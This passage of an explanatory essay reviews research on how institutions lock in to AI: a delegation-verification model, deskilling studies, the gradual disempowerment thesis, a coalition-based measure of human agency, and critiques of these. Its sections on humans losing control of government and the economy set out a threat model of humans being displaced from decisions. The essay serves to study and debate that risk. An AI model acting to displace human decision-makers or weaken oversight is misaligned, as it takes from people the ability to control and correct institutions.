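In Arthur's model, a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) considers what happens if the technology's results also get worse. It models people who use AI and must decide how carefully to check its work, but the same reasoning can apply to agencies.

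Two offices that rely on each other's records can face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to check the AI's output. Suppose each gets a benefit of 3 if both check and 2 if neither does. If only one checks, it gets 1, because it does the extra work and still receives bad records, while the other gets 4. Each office does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

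Hila then changes Arthur's equation. The benefit of using AI becomes

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

where n is the number of users, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is what each user gains from every other user. Quality may rise at first, but beyond some threshold it falls as n grows. One reason is that errors spread when people build on unchecked work. Another is that people who rarely check lose the ability to do so.

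In the example of the eleven agencies, let quality start at 12 and effort stay at 2, which gives the same starting benefit of 6 as before. Now suppose quality falls by 1 for each of the other agencies that automates after the first five. When all eleven have automated, quality is 7 and each agency gets 8.5 instead of 11. An agency that went back alone would still get only 8, so each one stays automated.

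If quality fell by 1.5 each time, the benefit would drop to 7.25 and agencies would start to leave. Falling quality therefore weakens lock-in, as long as the human alternative stays good. But if staff had lost enough skill to cut the starting benefit of human decisions from 8 to 6, an agency that went back alone would get only 6, so agencies would keep the bad system. In this example, the loss of human skill does more than the software's errors to keep agencies locked in. Hila accepts that heavy delegation can become unstable once undetected errors pile up.

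Hila also describes two better outcomes. A lasting minority of careful users might keep everyone else from giving up checks, or institutions might require people to disclose their use of AI and document their sources, with audits and penalties. In the model, no office gains from being the only careful one, which is a reason for such rules. But Hila argues that a threshold exists without estimating it from data, so an agency can't use the model to judge whether it is close to one.

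### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, by highlighting suspicious growths on the screen. They looked at 1,443 patients who had colonoscopies without the AI in the three months before or after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

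All 19 doctors were experienced, so this worrying drop suggests that even experts can get worse at a familiar task within months. But the study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the change. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, and tired doctors may miss more. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods.

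A later randomised experiment avoided these problems but studied beginners at a different task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Some who asked the assistant for explanations did well, so the harm depended partly on how people used it. The experiment covered a single short session, so it provides little evidence about effects over a career.

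The doctors in these studies may have lost a skill through lack of practice, while the programmers failed to gain one. Failing to gain skills is probably more serious for an institution in the long run. Experienced staff who are out of practice may recover their skills with some training, but if a generation of recruits never learned to judge a case, there may be nobody left to train them. The shortage of manual underwriters in American mortgage lending may be an early example.

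Neither study tested how quickly people could recover or catch up, which is what matters most for lock-in. Switching back would be only slightly harder if a skill returned after two weeks of practice, but could be impossible if it took ten years to rebuild. There is also little direct evidence on officials who decide cases. Unlike a doctor, who may learn of a missed adenoma at a later examination, officials often never find out that they were wrong, so practice alone may not maintain their judgement.

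Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions can pass a point of no return. Visible crises use up their money and their experts' time, so analysts who work on long-term problems leave. Once an institution's capacity falls far enough, rebuilding it means competing for funds with AI systems that already do the work. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach this point in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they adopt common safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and shouldn't be read as a forecast. The mechanism is plausible, and so is Sahoo's remedy of protecting some budgets and some human deliberation even when they look inefficient.

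### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the broadest claim about lock-in in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI system tried to seize power. Companies and states would replace people wherever machines did better, and those that refused would fall behind.

Their argument starts with why institutions serve people. One reason is deliberate control, such as voting. The other, which they think may matter more, is that institutions need people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices, and it needs most of them to obey the law voluntarily. Even a selfish government therefore has reasons to educate people, keep them reasonably content and listen to them.

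AI could remove those reasons. If machines produced most of the wealth, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies. They would then resemble rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources and tend to depend less on their citizens. If machines also did the policing, a government would have less to fear from protesters or from officers who refused orders.

Officials are part of this tie, because they can soften or resist what a government wants. In Michigan, unemployment staff were reluctant to accuse claimants of fraud, which protected honest people until MiDAS took over. But officials' discretion can also harm people, as it did when Dutch grant officers gave girls less money, so losing this tie isn't always bad.

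Kulveit and colleagues argue that one part of society can't be relied on to protect people from losing influence in another. If workers lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes, so they would have less power to object if it treated them badly. Economic power can also buy political influence, so losing human influence in one area makes losses elsewhere more likely.

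Some theories of lock-in distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich and well served but decide very little. In the worse one, people can't afford land or energy that AI systems use more productively, or they live under governments that don't need them, and humanity might die out.

The argument identifies a real source of popular power, but it may exaggerate how much that power depends on citizens' usefulness to the state. Most democracies spend heavily on retired people, who vote but do little paid work. Norway has remained a democracy despite its vast oil wealth, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. These examples suggest that voting and law can survive when a state needs its citizens' labour less, but they come from states where people still run the courts, ministries and police.

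In the scandals in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, software took over some of the judgement in one programme, while judges, journalists and legislators kept doing their jobs and eventually forced changes. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society in which AI has replaced many of those people too. No country has been through that, so the scandals are limited evidence of what would happen.

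### Counting who can decide

Claims about lost influence are hard to test without a way to measure influence. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes one based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach decisions. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

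Take a panel of five that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such groups.

| Members of the panel | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

On a five-member panel that decides by majority vote, three people can outvote two AI systems, but only if all three agree. If a third AI system replaces one of those people, the AI systems can decide without any human vote, and the two remaining people can't decide anything unless at least one AI system votes with them.

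Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people can lose power. An institution can remove people from decisions, give AI systems a share in making decisions, or let AI systems choose which options people see. At the extreme, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could consist entirely of people, as in a dictatorship, so its composition matters as well as its size.

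The greatest difficulty is knowing who can really decide. A count based on job titles would put Australia's aged care delegates in the decisive coalition, although they have to follow the algorithm's result. Researchers would have to look at what happens when an official disagrees with the software, and at whether the software controls the agenda, for instance by selecting which claims an investigator reads.

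Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. The test would probably be more useful, because an institution can meet the minimum with people who have lost the skill to decide.

### What people feel they are losing

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied how citizens view dependence on AI. In their experiment, 1,198 people in the UK read short scenarios about taxes, welfare and bail. Some read that officials did the work. Others read about the benefits of using AI, and some of these also read a warning that government would become dependent on AI and lose its own expertise.

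Participants then rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as one saying that the country was losing control over important government decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.14 for people who read about human officials and 5.43 for those who read the warning about dependence. Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points. People may therefore welcome a more efficient service and still feel that they have less say.

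The results describe reactions to hypothetical scenarios, not how much control anyone had lost. Warnings that AI decisions were hard to understand or hard to challenge had almost the same effect as the warning about dependence, so people may have been responding to bad news about AI in general. It's also unclear how long the effect of one short text would last. Still, in each group that read a warning, about two-thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI. If real dependence became as visible as it was in the scenarios, governments might face strong opposition.

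### Resistance and different paths

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the possibility of such opposition central to its critique of gradual disempowerment. It objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, each loss of influence leads to the next, and hardly anyone successfully fights back. But people form opinions about a technology, organise against it and elect politicians who restrict it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI.

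Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths, because their laws and political systems differ. Past choices can constrain later ones, but politics can settle a contest between technologies, as Britain's Parliament did with a law on railway gauges in 1846. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a social upheaval that changes or stops its development. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity, in contrast to the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms society.

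The demand for specific mechanisms is fair, because "people will lose influence" is much harder to check than a claim about which officials lose which powers and who would object. Several automated systems have also met the resistance that Jedlička expects, including Poland's profiling of unemployed people and Australia's aged care algorithm.

But resistance doesn't always restore what people lost. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, and argue that AI could help governments predict and suppress it. Jedlička also concedes that the critique doesn't specify when each mechanism will be decisive. The critique shows that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable, but it gives no reason to think it unlikely in any particular country.

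### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason to doubt drastic predictions. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. Adoption is slow because organisations must change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

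Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because of regulation and the need for testing. They also expect many jobs to shift towards specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. On this view, institutions will have time to notice problems and adjust, and the best policy is to make society resilient to many possible failures.

The argument is about adoption, so rapid progress in AI capabilities doesn't refute it. But the record on how quickly institutions adopt automation is mixed. About two-thirds of American mortgages went through automated underwriting within seven years of its introduction, and Michigan automated fraud findings on the day its system went live. Institutions can move quickly when a system saves money and the people harmed by its mistakes have little power.

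Slow change also doesn't prevent lock-in. An institution that takes 20 years to build its work around a system may need just as long to leave it. If people's jobs turn into supervision, it matters whether they can still supervise well, and the research on bail judges and caseworkers gives some reason to doubt that they can. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that institutions will often have time to act, but institutions may not use that time.

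### What each account predicts

These accounts differ in what they lead one to expect over the next few decades.

| Account | What observers should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur and Pierson | Leaving a system costs more the longer an agency has used it and the more partners share it | Agencies that leave late pay no more than those that leave early |
| Liebowitz and Margolis | Institutions leave a worse system once the known gain exceeds the cost of switching | They stay for years although the gain plainly exceeds the cost |
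| Hila | Beyond some level of adoption, errors increase and people catch fewer of them | Errors stay flat or fall as adoption spreads, even without stricter rules on checking |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Governments respond less to citizens as they come to need fewer workers, officials and taxpayers | Governments stay as responsive where they depend least on human work |
| Jedlička | Organised opposition changes how institutions use AI, and countries diverge | Countries adopt AI in similar ways despite different politics, with little effective opposition |
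| Narayanan and Kapoor | High-stakes work changes slowly, and people keep effective control as supervisors | Institutions quickly replace people in high-stakes work, or keep supervisors who can't correct the system |

Several of these could be true at once. For instance, people might keep control in some countries and lose it in others. Jedlička allows that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it, so a few calm years would be little evidence of who is right.

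Some of the predictions can be tested now. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much economic output comes from AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how well democratic processes still influence results. An agency could also run a version of the test Moon and Boudreaux recommend. Once a year, one office could decide a random sample of cases without the software, while independent reviewers checked the results. If those cases took twice as long as usual in the first year and four times as long in the fifth, or the error rate kept rising, the agency would know that going back was getting harder before it needed to do so.
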